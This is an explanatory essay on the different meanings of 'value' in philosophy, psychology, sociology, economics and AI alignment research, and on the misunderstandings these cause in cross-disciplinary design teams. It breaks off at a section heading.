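# What "value" means in different disciplines, and the misunderstandings this causes in AI research

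## The several things the word "value" can name

In AI research, the word "value" can name a number in a program, the worth of a thing, or something that a person cares about. People from many disciplines work in the field, and most of them use the word as their own discipline taught them to. The uses are related, which makes them easy to confuse.

These disciplines meet most often in work on value alignment, which tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, however one understands them. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers on the subject in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and found that researchers often divide it into a normative problem (which values should a system follow?) and a technical problem (how does one get it to follow them?). Very few people have the training for both. Philosophers and lawyers have long worked on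 the normative problem, psychologists and anthropologists know how to find out what people care about, economists and political scientists study how to combine the wishes of many people, and computer scientists build the systems. McKinlay and colleagues judge that the main barrier to cooperation is translating ideas from one field to another. They drew mostly on papers that a database had classed as computer science, so their judgment largely reflects that field's view.

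According to the encyclopedia article *Value and Valuation* (Frankena, 1967), "value" used to mean the worth of a thing, mainly its economic worth, and economists made it a technical term. Nineteenth-century German philosophers, including Nietzsche, then broadened its meaning. In the 1890s the Austrians Alexius Meinong and Christian von Ehrenfels developed a general theory of value meant to cover ethics, aesthetics, economics and law. American philosophers welcomed the idea around the time of the First World War, and it later spread to psychology, the social sciences and ordinary speech. Frankena thought the word had come to be used so loosely that he advised writers to use "good" and "right" instead whenever they could. Philosophers did not follow this advice, and they use even the name of the subject, "value theory", in at least three ways, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's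 *Value Theory* (2008). The broadest use covers all of moral and political philosophy and aesthetics, while the narrowest covers roughly the study of which things are good.

### Numbers, worth, and what people care about

A numerical value is the quantity assigned to a variable, a state or an outcome. The age field in a patient's hospital record may have the value 71, which doesn't imply that being 71 is good. Value can also mean worth, which is how good a thing is, in itself or for some purpose. An intensive-care bed, for example, has great worth to a patient who cannot breathe. A person's values are the things they care about and try to act on. A nurse's values might include honesty with families or fairness between patients.

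Context usually makes the meaning clear. In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025) study how a person and an AI system can interpret the same request differently, such as a request to make a poster appealing to a five-year-old. They treat "bright" as a value of the poster's colour and "rounded" as a value of its lettering, which extends the programmer's sense of the word from numbers to settings. They also write of a designer's "goals, values, motivations", and few readers will confuse the two senses. Confusion is more likely when a phrase fits either sense. "The system's values" might mean its settings or its principles, and the "value function" in reinforcement learning estimates future reward and has nothing to do with principles.

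Uses of "value" also differ in whether a value can be negative. Frankena points out that some writers use "value" like "temperature", for a whole scale with a positive side, a negative side and a zero. In this sense, an outcome can have a value of minus three. But a person's values include only things on the positive side, so cruelty does not count as one of a kind person's values, even a negative one.

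### Held values and justified values

"Her values" and "American values" normally refer to what she or Americans think is good. But people also use "values" for things that really are good, whatever anyone thinks of them. Frankena separates these two uses. Much of the confusion between disciplines comes from switching between them.

A held value is something that a person or group treats as important. A justified value is something that there is good reason to treat as important, whether or not anyone does. Something can be both, but people can also hold values without good reason or fail to hold values that are justified. For example, a man may hold a grudge for thirty years with no good reason, and a student may not care about sleep despite having excellent reason to.

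The evidence for each is different too. To find out whether people hold privacy as a value, researchers can ask them or watch what they do when keeping it requires giving something else up. To find out whether privacy is a justified value, they have to argue about what happens to people without it and what people could reasonably object to. A survey may supply a premise for that argument, but a finding that nine in ten users click "accept" does not settle whether the privacy they gave up was worth keeping.

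Some people think that a thing is valuable only in the sense that somebody values it. Frankena thought this was a hidden assumption in much talk of "values". It may be true, but it is a philosophical thesis, and stating it requires both "valuable" and "values". The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry came close to holding it, since he defined a good thing as one in which somebody takes a favourable interest. Even he insisted that desiring a thing and judging it to have value are separate acts.

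Published definitions of alignment conflate justified values with the values people happen to hold. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) quotes one in which an aligned AI does what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society". The words "morally ought" refer to justified values, but the rest of the definition defers to whatever values the individual or society holds. If a society approves of something wicked, the definition leaves it unclear what an aligned system would do.

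### Four concepts in the philosophy of science

Even people with the same training can mean different things by "value". Philosophers of science, for example, have argued for decades about the place of values in research. Much of the argument concerns the "value-free ideal", the view that scientists should keep social and ethical values out of the core of their reasoning, where they weigh evidence and accept or reject results. Elliott and Korf (2024), in *Values in Science*, reviewed this literature and found four different concepts called "value".

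Some authors use "value" to mean a criterion for choice. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as marks of a good theory, and called them values because they influence a scientist's choice without dictating it. Others mean any causal factor that influences a scientist's decisions, including a worry about job security or a bias the scientist has never noticed. A third group, which includes many social scientists, means beliefs or attitudes about desirable things. The philosopher Eric Winsberg gives this concept a mathematical form, in which values are numerically weighted preferences over outcomes. Decision theorists use the word "utilities" for numbers that are higher for more preferred outcomes. Other authors mean the desirable things themselves, such as freedom, equality and honesty.

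All four can be present in a single laboratory. Suppose a team is assessing whether a chemical is safe, an example Elliott and Korf use several times. Speed and ease of use may be criteria for choosing a test method, and a payment from the manufacturer may be a causal factor. The conviction that it is worse to miss a poison than to restrict a harmless substance is a belief about what is desirable, and public health is the desirable thing.

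How to handle "values in science" then depends on which of these is meant. It may make sense to exclude a scientist with a severe conflict of interest from assessing a chemical's safety, but somebody still has to decide how much evidence is enough to call the chemical safe. Elliott and Korf show that the standard arguments against the value-free ideal also differ in which kinds of value they allow. One argument is that scientists must use background assumptions to get from data to conclusions, and it allows causal factors of nearly every kind so long as critics can examine them. Another is that mistaken conclusions can do harm, and it justifies only ethical judgements about which risks are acceptable. A person could consistently accept the ideal for some kinds of value and reject it for others. Yet writers have often treated these questions as a single debate about one ideal, and Elliott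 and Korf cite Elliott's own earlier overview as an example.

In their handbook introduction, *An Introduction to Values and Science*, Elliott and Richards describe how easily the two sides then "talk past each other". A defender of the ideal insists that scientists can avoid consciously appealing to social values, while an opponent insists that they ought to take social values into account. Both could be right, because the defender is talking about what motivates scientists and the opponent about what would justify their choices.

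Elliott and Korf read papers closely but did not count how many mix the concepts, so the size of the problem is unknown. They also admit that the concepts overlap, since a belief about what is desirable can serve as a criterion and can also act as a cause. Still, the writers they studied are philosophers, whose work is drawing distinctions and who write for each other in the same journals. A mixed team of engineers and lawyers has less protection against confusing the concepts.

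### Disagreeing about a word and disagreeing about the world

People who use "value" differently are sometimes still talking about the same thing. Philosophers distinguish a concept, which is a general idea, from a conception, which is a particular way of spelling it out. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Concepts and Conceptions* (2004), a guide for law students, illustrates the difference with two examples. If one lawyer uses "cause" to mean legal cause and another uses it to mean cause in fact, they are using one word for two concepts and have nothing to argue about until they notice. But two people who think that the good is pleasure and that it is a flourishing life, respectively, really do disagree, because they hold rival conceptions of the same concept.

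By this test, numerical value and justified value are plainly different concepts. Held value and justified value are also different, because we can say without contradiction that the man values his grudge and that the grudge is not worth keeping. But two philosophers who disagree about whether pleasure is the only justified value are using the same concept and have rival conceptions of it.

The distinction has limits. Brun (2022), in *Re-engineering contested concepts*, traces its most influential form to the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that rival theories of justice share a common core. Brun replies that the supposed core is often a proposal from one side that the other never accepted. Opponents can still have a proper argument if they share less than a definition, such as a few clear cases. Most people agree, for example, that Sweden is a democracy and North Korea is not.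 The same is probably true of values. A team may never agree on a definition and still agree that a system that tricks its users into spending money has failed to respect them.

A dispute is substantive, rather than merely verbal, if it remains once the parties have clarified what they mean by their words. *Verbal Disputes*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, starts from an old puzzle of William James's, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so a dispute over whether he went round it is merely verbal.

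Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and see whether the parties still disagree. People arguing over whether a defendant is a murderer can drop the word and still disagree about who held the knife, but those arguing over whether Pluto is a planet may find nothing left to dispute. Many disputes are partly verbal, with a real disagreement underneath. The test can fail when the banned word expresses an idea too basic to put any other way, as "good" may. Chalmers also notes the opposite case, which a team is less likely to spot, where people can seem to agree only because they understand a word differently.

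### A line in a project brief

Suppose that a company is building a video service, and the project brief says: "The system shall respect users' values." Four people read it.

- A philosopher would set out to determine which of the things users care about there is good reason to protect, and what respect requires when those things conflict.
- A psychologist would set out to measure what the users in fact treat as important, with questionnaires or by observing what they do.
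- An engineer would set out to collect users' choices between possible outputs, fit a reward function to those choices, and train the system to maximise the reward.
- A lawyer would set out to identify the users' rights and legally protected interests, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, and to check that the service does not infringe them without justification.

Reward here is the numerical signal that developers train a learning system to maximise. The engineer's plan follows the usual approach in alignment research, as *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes it. These are typical first steps, but some members of each profession would object to them. Some engineers would rather write explicit rules than learn from choices, and some philosophers doubt that there are any justified values to find.

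All four can sign the brief, which is the apparent agreement that Chalmers describes. Their differences emerge when a user watches clips until two in the morning. The engineer sees a steady preference for one more clip in the data. The psychologist finds from a questionnaire that this user ranks sleep and family well above entertainment. The philosopher asks whether the user has good reason to want those hours back, and whether that is any of the company's business. The lawyer may find that nobody has broken a rule. Each could build a service that meets the brief as he or she reads it, but the services would behave differently late at night.

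If the team bans the word "values", part of the difficulty disappears. The engineer and the psychologist can agree that the user keeps choosing another clip and that the user puts sleep first when asked. Someone still has to decide which of these the service should act on when they conflict, and clearer wording will not settle that. If the brief is part of a contract, the team also cannot leave the word undefined. Chalmers counts contracts among the cases where a question about a word has practical consequences, because somebody has to decide what the word covers before anyone can say whether the supplier has delivered.

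## Philosophy: values as what there is reason to care about

The philosopher on the video-service team asked which of the things users care about are worth protecting. In asking this, the philosopher assumed that calling something valuable is a claim that can be mistaken even if nearly everyone makes it, much as people can be wrong about whether a mushroom is safe to eat. So a survey of what people value cannot settle which of those values are justified.

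In *What is Design for Values?*, a statement of principles, the Delft Design for Values institute at a Dutch technical university says that designers should always find out the values of the people their designs affect. But some of those people may hold values that nobody can morally justify, such as racist ones, and these should play no part in the design. The institute wants products that are morally acceptable as well as socially accepted.

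If seven in ten users of a flatmate-matching app say in a survey that they would rather not live with someone of another race, the designers should record this, because it means that some users will face repeated rejection and that a system trained on past matches would learn to repeat the pattern. But they should not build a race filter. Most people would say that the filter would be wrong however large the majority in favour of it. This is hard to explain if values are only what people care about. The rejected users' wishes would count against the filter, but the case for it would grow stronger as the racist majority grew, and at ninety-nine in a hundred it might win.

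The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) describes another argument by the English philosopher G. E. Moore against treating value claims as reports of attitudes. If "the filter is good" only meant "I approve of the filter", one person could call it good and another bad, and both would be telling the truth. They would not be disagreeing, yet they plainly are. The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson later answered that moral judgements express feelings rather than report them, so they can conflict without being true or false. Moore at first conceded that this view had as good a claim to be true as his own, then changed his mind. Stevenson's followers would not call a value claim mistaken in the way that a factual claim can be. But they too can deny that a survey settles whether the filter is good, because reporting that most people favour it is different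 from favouring it.

### From "is" to "ought"

In the eighteenth century, David Hume complained that writers on morals moved from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Philosophers usually take the lesson to be that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. "Most users let the next clip play" does not entail "the service ought to play the next clip". The argument needs another premise, such as "the service ought to give users what they choose". Adding that premise makes the argument valid, but viewing figures cannot justify the premise, so it needs a separate defence. Facts still matter a great deal. For example, anyone who accepts that the service should not damage its users' health will want to know how much sleep they are losing.

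In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) applies Hume's point to AI systems that learn from human choices. A person who picks one answer over another may be acting on a deep conviction or a whim, conforming to others, misunderstanding the options or trying to influence the system. The recorded choice is the same in every case. Spizzirri concludes that no amount of such data can determine what the system ought to do.

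The conclusion is sound, but the example mixes two problems. Interviews might help establish whether someone chose from conviction or on a whim, since that is a fact about the person. Hume's gap would remain even then, because people can be sincerely convinced of something wrong. Developers might instead assume that the system ought to serve some particular aim, and use the data only to fill in the details. Spizzirri replies that this only moves the gap, since the assumption is itself a view about what ought to be done.

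### Intrinsic and instrumental value

Money has instrumental value, meaning it is good because of what it leads to. It may pay for a flat near a good school, and the school may lead to an education. We can keep asking what is good about each of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) presents the traditional view that the questions must end with something good for its own sake. Philosophers say such a thing has intrinsic value, and common candidates are pleasure, knowledge and friendship.

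The distinction can affect how a team designs a system. Suppose a company secretly copies a woman's diary and stores it where nobody ever reads it. If privacy is only instrumentally valuable, as protection against blackmail or discrimination, it is hard to say what she has lost, but if it is intrinsically valuable, she has lost something even though nobody reads the copy. A team that takes the instrumental view might focus on preventing leaks, while one that takes the intrinsic view has a reason not to copy the diary at all.

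Many things have both kinds of value, and some are hard to classify. Moore proposed testing for intrinsic value by imagining that a thing existed entirely alone and asking whether that would be good. The pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation would do badly on this test, since without its history it is an ordinary pen. Yet the philosopher Shelly Kagan suggests that it may be valuable for its own sake because of that history. John Dewey, the American pragmatist, doubted that there could be a permanent list of intrinsic goods, because what is an end in one situation becomes a means in another.

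What is good for someone can also differ from what is good overall. Health is good for a villain, but it may not be good that the villain has it. Similarly, an assistant could do what is good for its user and still make things worse overall.

### One value or many

Jeremy Bentham, a founder of utilitarianism, thought pleasure was the only intrinsic value. This makes him a monist about value, someone who thinks all value reduces to one kind. Pluralists think there are several irreducible kinds. Monists and pluralists often agree that something is valuable but disagree about why. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, John Stuart Mill thought knowledge important but was committed to valuing it as a means to happiness, whereas G. E. Moore thought it good in itself.

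Monists ask why pleasure and knowledge should both be values. They suspect that any answer would have to name a deeper value that explains both. Pluralists reply that monists' explanations also have to end somewhere, and that ending with five basic values is no stranger than ending with one.

Monism runs into trouble when it conflicts with ordinary judgements about what is valuable. Suppose a widower discovers that his happy marriage rested on a lie, and that knowing this never brings anyone any pleasure. A monist about pleasure must find a hidden benefit or conclude that the knowledge was worthless. A pluralist can say that knowing the truth was worth something anyway, but then has to explain how to choose when values conflict. Pluralists have proposed several ways of comparing different values, such as Ruth Chang's idea of a broader "covering value" that includes them (Steinert 2023, *Philosophy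 and Value*). Critics think such proposals turn out to be forms of monism when examined closely.

### When neither option is better

Some pluralists say that two values can be incommensurable, meaning that no single scale measures both. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, warns that philosophers have used the word for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Sometimes it means only that nobody can say how much better one thing is than another, even when someone is sure which is better, as with porridge over cereal for breakfast. In a stronger sense, two things are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good.

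The small-improvement argument aims to show that this stronger kind exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. With a pay rise as the small improvement, the argument goes like this:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
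2. The same legal career with slightly higher pay is better than the original legal career.
3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than the musical career.
4. If the original careers were equally good, anything better than the legal career would also be better than the musical one. Steps 2 and 3 show that this is not so, and therefore the original careers are not equally good.
5. So the legal career is not better than the musical career, worse than it or equal to it.

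If two parcels balance exactly on a perfectly sensitive pair of scales, adding a coin to one side tips the scales. If the coin makes no difference, something other than an exact balance was holding them level.

One reply is that step 1 is false and one career is better, though nobody can tell which. Another, which John Broome defends, is that "better" is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even if we know exactly how many hairs they have. In the same way, there may be no definite answer about which career is better.

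Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, accepts that neither career is better and that they are not equal, but argues that they can still be compared through a fourth relation, being "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a line of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, in which each is slightly less creative than the one before. The last is clearly less creative than Mozart, so the two can be compared. Chang thinks that the small difference between one sculptor and the next cannot make comparison with Mozart possible for one but impossible for the other. Every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo, can therefore be compared with Mozart.

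Having several values is not enough to make things incommensurable. Many people cannot say whether Mozart or the sculptor Rodin was the better artist. If this were only because one excelled at music and the other at sculpture, they would have the same trouble comparing Rodin with Salieri, a lesser composer than Mozart, but most would rank Rodin higher. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri holds that human values are both numerous and often incommensurable, and concludes that no consistent utility function, which gives each outcome a single number, can fully represent them. That conclusion depends on the stronger kind of incommensurability, whose existence Broome and others deny.

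Whoever is right, people and machines still have to choose. Under a rule that says to pick an option at least as good as every other, Raz's chooser has no permitted career. A looser rule permits any option that no other option beats, so either career will do. But this rule would also let a clarinettist switch to a slightly worse legal career, then to a slightly worse musical one, and then pay to get the first musical career back, leaving her where she started with less money. Broome answers that choosing one option over another also commits a person against worse versions of the rejected option, unless she disowns the earlier choice. A system that makes a long series of decisions for the same person would also face this problem of circular choices.

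### What makes something valuable

Philosophers who agree that friendship is valuable may disagree about what it is to be valuable. Moore thought that goodness was a simple property that science could not detect and nobody could define in other terms. His best-known argument is against definitions such as "good means pleasant". Someone who knows that an experience is pleasant can still sensibly ask whether it is good. If the two words meant the same, that question would be as pointless as asking whether a pleasant experience is pleasant. The same argument works against "good means what users prefer".

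Critics answer that people could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O, and it was. Goodness might likewise turn out to be a natural property, even though the word "good" differs in meaning from the name of that property. Moore's defenders reply that goodness is not the kind of thing a science could identify in this way. More than a century after Moore made the argument, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds nothing like a consensus on it.

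According to Steinert, T. M. Scanlon thinks that to call something valuable is to say that it has other properties that give us reasons to favour it. For example, the reasons to protect a clean river are that fish live in it and children can swim there. The river's goodness is not a further reason, so Scanlon says that goodness "passes the buck" to these other properties. This account is useful to a design team because, instead of asking whether privacy is valuable, the team can ask what reasons there are to favour it and examine them one at a time.

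However, not every reason to value a thing makes it valuable. Philosophers imagine a demon who threatens to torture people unless they value him for his own sake. They have an excellent reason to value him, but he is not good. Philosophers who define value in terms of reasons therefore have to say which reasons count, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they are still arguing about it.

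Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) connects value with the different attitudes it makes sense to take towards things. We may love a friend, respect a stranger, admire a painting and merely use a hammer. It is a mistake to treat a friend as we treat a hammer, however highly we rate the hammer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her example of a person who can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson thinks this person would ordinarily ask what she owes her mother and her friend, rather than which has more value overall. Chang objects that people sometimes must make comparisons that Anderson considers pointless, and adds that two things can be comparable without sharing a common ingredient.

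Others think that value depends on the valuer's own attitudes. Thomas Hobbes held that a thing is good because somebody desires it, and Hume thought that we project our feelings onto what we call good. This view needs no mysterious properties, and it easily explains why people are moved by what they value. It can also allow for mistakes, because many of its supporters tie value to what a person would want if well informed and thinking clearly. They can say that many racists are mistaken about what is good, since much racism rests on false beliefs. The hard case is a racist who has the facts right and still wants the filter. Moore and Scanlon could say that he is wrong, but on this view the filter may really be good from his standpoint, though other people may have every reason to stop him.

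### Why a list of values is not enough

Philosophers call "good" and "bad" thin concepts because they evaluate a thing without describing it. "Brave" and "cowardly" are thick concepts, which do both (Steinert, 2023, *A Bridge Between Disciplines*). If someone calls a firefighter brave, we learn both that she faced danger and that the speaker admires her. Thick concepts differ from thick descriptions, which are accounts of a value that include its social setting. Some philosophers think that the fact and the evaluation in a thick concept cannot be separated, which would make the line between "is" and "ought" less clear. Others think that "brave" is just a description with approval added.

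A typical list of values for an AI project is "fairness, privacy, autonomy." These words are more specific than "good". Publishing patients' records without their consent, for example, breaches privacy on almost any understanding of the word. But the words leave most of the decisions open. Suppose an app shows parents where their fifteen-year-old daughter is. Encryption may be enough if privacy means keeping her location from strangers, but if it includes keeping some of her movements from her parents, the app's main function is the problem. "Autonomy" might refer to the parents' freedom to bring up their child or to the child's freedom to go about alone. And if the app would make her safer, the list doesn't specify how much privacy she should give up for that.

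Spizzirri gives examples from AI. A "transparent" system might be one that explains its answers clearly or one whose explanations match how it actually reached them, and a system could do one without the other. "Consent" might mean that a user clicked to approve an action, or that she approved it without being manipulated. The instruction to be "helpful and harmless" combines two aims that can conflict, without specifying which takes priority. To make progress, a team has to say why each value matters in the case at hand. For example, if the point of transparency is to let a patient challenge a diagnosis, a clear explanation doesn't help unless it matches how the system reached that diagnosis.

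### If philosophers disagree, what can builders use?

Engineers and social scientists may object that philosophical accounts of value don't help them. Philosophers have argued about value for more than two thousand years and still disagree about what it is and how many kinds there are. A survey at least produces a result, and a team with a deadline cannot wait for philosophers to agree.

Part of the answer is that philosophers disagree less about cases than about theories. Mill and Moore could both have supported a public library. Hardly any current theory of value would recommend the race filter, though different theories would give different explanations of what is wrong with it. William Frankena compiled a long list of things philosophers have considered intrinsically good, including life, knowledge, friendship, beauty, freedom and a just distribution of goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia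 of Philosophy observes that almost every philosopher's answer appears on it. Philosophers don't agree on the whole list, since Bentham thought only pleasure was intrinsically good. But he would have valued many of the other items as means to pleasure, and a builder often needs to know only that a thing is worth protecting. The agreement is least useful for trade-offs, where teams most need help. Two people may both value privacy and safety and still disagree about the location app.

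People who disagree about what to do can also sometimes agree on a fair way of deciding. They might agree to hear from those whom the system affects, including the teenagers, publish the reasons for the decision, and let people appeal against it. Delft Design for Values asks for a design process that is "inclusive, transparent and accountable". But this is another short list of values, and it leaves open who decides if people still disagree after everyone has been heard. A majority vote is one option, but the flatmate app's users would vote for the race filter. A fair procedure therefore needs limits on what it may decide, and people have to justify those limits with reasons that do not depend on the vote.

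## Social science: values as what people care about, and as what they will pay

Social scientists treat values as facts about people and study them much as they study incomes or friendships. A sociologist who reports that a village prizes obedience in its daughters is describing a held value, and she need not approve of it. A design team that wants to set aside the wishes of a racist majority first needs this kind of research to find out what those wishes are.

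Social scientists disagree about what evidence to use when studying values. Most psychologists who study values ask individuals what matters to them. Many sociologists and anthropologists study the values a group shares and how its members live by them, and economists study what people will give up to get something. These approaches can give quite different pictures of the same person. A man may tell a psychologist that his family comes first, live in a town where people expect a good father to work long hours, and take every extra shift at double pay.

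### Psychology: what a person puts first

Most psychologists study what people consider important rather than the worth of objects, as Steinert notes in *Psychology and Value* (2023). In an influential 1973 definition, the American social psychologist Milton Rokeach described values as "enduring beliefs that a specific mode of conduct or end state of ..." is personally or socially preferable to its opposite.

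Rokeach listed 36 values, of which eighteen are end states, such as pleasure and self-respect, and eighteen are ways of behaving, such as politeness and courage. He thought everyone holds all 36 and people differ only in how they order them, so his questionnaire asked people to rank each list of eighteen. Two colleagues may both believe in honesty and politeness, but the one who ranks honesty higher is more likely to tell the boss that his plan is bad.

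Most psychologists today use Shalom Schwartz's account of values. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and "serve as guiding principles in people's lives". "Desirable" here means that the person finds the goal worth pursuing, so a bully's wish to dominate others counts as one of his values, although few philosophers would call it justified.

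Schwartz starts from three things that every human being has to cope with: the needs of the body, the need to coordinate with other people, and the need of groups to survive. Conformity, for instance, is a value because groups fall apart unless their members restrain impulses that would hurt others. Since people everywhere face these demands, he expects people everywhere to recognise the same ten values, which fall into four groups:

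- **Openness to change:** self-direction (thinking and acting independently) and stimulation (excitement and novelty).
- **Self-transcendence:** universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) and benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to).
- **Conservation:** tradition, conformity and security.
- **Self-enhancement:** achievement and power.

Hedonism, the pursuit of pleasure, is the tenth value and belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement.

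Other psychologists had listed values before. Schwartz's main innovation was to arrange his in a circle according to how easily a person can pursue them together. The order is self-direction, universalism, benevolence, conformity and tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism and stimulation, which leads back to self-direction. Neighbouring values are compatible, and values on opposite sides conflict. For example, working for a promotion can bring both achievement and power but leave no time for benevolence, such as helping a struggling colleague.

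The circle lets psychologists predict a whole pattern of attitudes from one or two values. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* describes a test with more than 35,000 people in the European Social Survey, a study repeated every two years. Respondents said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. As Schwartz expected, people who prioritized tradition and conformity tended to agree less, and people who prioritized universalism and hedonism tended to agree more.

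Values also shift with people's circumstances. According to Schwartz, people usually come to care more about what they can attain and less about what they cannot. For example, workers whose jobs give them freedom of choice come to value self-direction more. Power and security are exceptions, because people who live through economic hardship care more about them than people who live in comfort. A survey of held values therefore describes people in their present situation, which a designer's product may change.

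### How the questionnaire measures priorities

Asking people about political goals can mislead. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart sorted people into "materialists" and "postmaterialists" by asking which goals their country should pursue, and one of the options was fighting rising prices. When other researchers replaced that option with creating more jobs, the number of materialists changed substantially. More people chose jobs when unemployment was high and prices when inflation was high, so their answers partly reflected the state of the economy.

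Schwartz therefore keeps his questions general. He also avoids the word "values", because many people have never put theirs into words. In his Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read short descriptions of people, such as a woman who likes to think up new ideas and do things her own way. They rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". He simplified the language until eleven-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood it.

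Some people say that nearly every portrait resembles them, and others say that few do. Researchers correct for this by comparing each answer with the respondent's own average. If Ana rates her resemblance to an ambitious person 5 out of 6 and her average across all the portraits is 5.5, ambition is half a point below her average. If Ben rates his resemblance to the same person 4 and his average is 3, ambition is a full point above his. Ambition therefore has a higher priority for Ben, even though Ana's raw score is higher. Schwartz argues for measuring relative priority because most decisions involve several values at once. Going to church may serve tradition and security at the expense of pleasure and independence, so the decision to go depends on how a person weighs these values against each other.

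People may endorse ideals that they don't act on. Sagiv, Roccas and colleagues (2017), in *Personal values in human life*, acknowledge that personal values "reflect what people think and state about themselves". Schwartz replies that scores on values questionnaires are related to what people do, including how they vote, what they study and whether they cooperate. In studies in Finland and Israel, people who tended to present themselves favorably were no more likely than others to rate values as important. This is fair evidence that the answers are informative, but it doesn't show that they predict what a particular person will do on a particular occasion.

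### Where the circle holds and where it does not

Schwartz reports finding the circle in samples totalling more than 64,000 people from 67 countries, though most of the samples were of schoolteachers or university students. Researchers in 18 countries added values they thought he had missed, and each fitted into one of the ten. When he tried the portraits on other groups, the pattern was clear in almost all of them. Among Black South Africans and twelve-year-old Ugandan girls, a few of the ten values were hard to tell apart.

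Nationally representative samples gave similar support at first. *The Structural Organization of Human Values* (Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz, 2011) analysed 71 of them from 32 countries in the European Social Survey and concluded that the values formed a circle. *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries Still Remains an Ellipse* (Strack and Dobewall, 2012) used the same survey, with one more round of data, and found much weaker support. The contrast between growth values, such as self-direction, and protective values, such as security, accounted for 22% of the variation in people's answers in Austria in 2002, but only 2% in Turkey in 2008. It also accounted for less than 5% in some or all of the samples from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Ukraine.

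Where this contrast is weak, the circle flattens towards a line, with values centred on oneself at one end and values centred on other people at the other. Universalism and security, which are far apart on the circle, end up on the same side. Strack and Dobewall found that this closely followed a country's level of development. The way people answer questionnaires may partly explain the flattening, because respondents in countries with a flatter circle were also more inclined to give every portrait a similar score.

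The method of analysis matters too. Researchers usually test the theory by drawing a map on which questions that people answer in similar ways lie close together. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, point out that this technique tends to produce circles. They applied a stricter test to 318 sets of results from 251,239 people, after sorting the sets into eight clusters with similar patterns. Only three of the clusters fitted the circle well. The method also affects how many values researchers find. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, uses maps and finds all ten values in 79% of the samples that used the European Social Survey's short questionnaire. Researchers who used a stricter statistical model could separate only seven.

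Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) tested a longer questionnaire on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. It divides the circle into 19 narrower values. All 49 groups matched the overall pattern on one dimension of the map, and 40 matched it on the other. Only Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly failed to match. In about half of the groups, people's answers did not cleanly separate achievement from two kinds of power. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that fine distinctions between forms of self-interest may matter less to people who are struggling to get by.

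They also warn against comparing different countries' average scores, because the same score may reflect different strengths of feeling in each country. A company could reasonably use the questionnaire to learn whether its Brazilian users put security above novelty, but it would have weak grounds for concluding that Brazilians care more about security than Finns do. Some computer scientists have built formal models on the theory, and these models have the same limits.

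### Sociology and anthropology: what a group shares and does

An anthropologist might object that the portraits leave out nearly everything interesting. Two women may both say that respecting tradition is very much like them, though one means covering her hair and the other means roasting a goose at Christmas. Their high scores on tradition help predict how they vote, but someone designing a product for either woman would need to know which customs she keeps, who expects her to keep them and what happens if she doesn't.

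Sociologists and anthropologists therefore pay more attention to what people share. Talcott Parsons, a leading mid-twentieth-century American sociologist, thought that a common core of values holds a society together. Max Weber had argued earlier that modern society has separate spheres with different ultimate values, such as power in politics and financial gain in business. Many anthropologists study the activities through which people create and maintain values. These can involve rituals or exemplars, which are people or institutions that realise a value as fully as the culture allows. For example, a town that prizes courage may teach it mainly through the story of one lifeboat crew.

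David Graeber, an American anthropologist, tried to work out what his colleagues meant by the word. Graeber (2001), in *Three Ways of Talking about Value*, found it very difficult to tell which theory, if any, an author who wrote about "value" was relying on. He distinguished three senses:

- In the sociological sense, values are conceptions of what is good, proper or desirable in human life. An anthropologist uses this sense when writing that the Hurons of the seventeenth century prized individual autonomy.
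- In the economic sense, value is how much people desire a thing, and in particular how much Graeber says others are "willing to give up" to get it. The market value of a house is an example.
- In the linguistic sense, value is meaningful difference. The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure argued that a word gets its meaning from its contrast with other words. English "sheep" differs in value from French "mouton", because English speakers have the separate word "mutton" for the meat.

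A wedding ring has value in all three senses. It stands for fidelity, which the couple consider good. A jeweller would pay a certain sum for it. And it means "married" only because it differs from other rings and sits on a particular finger. Graeber noticed that anthropologists often feel the three senses are the same on some deep level, but he found hardly anyone willing to describe a theory that would unite them. He suspected that the word's ambiguity was part of its appeal.

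### Do values explain what people do?

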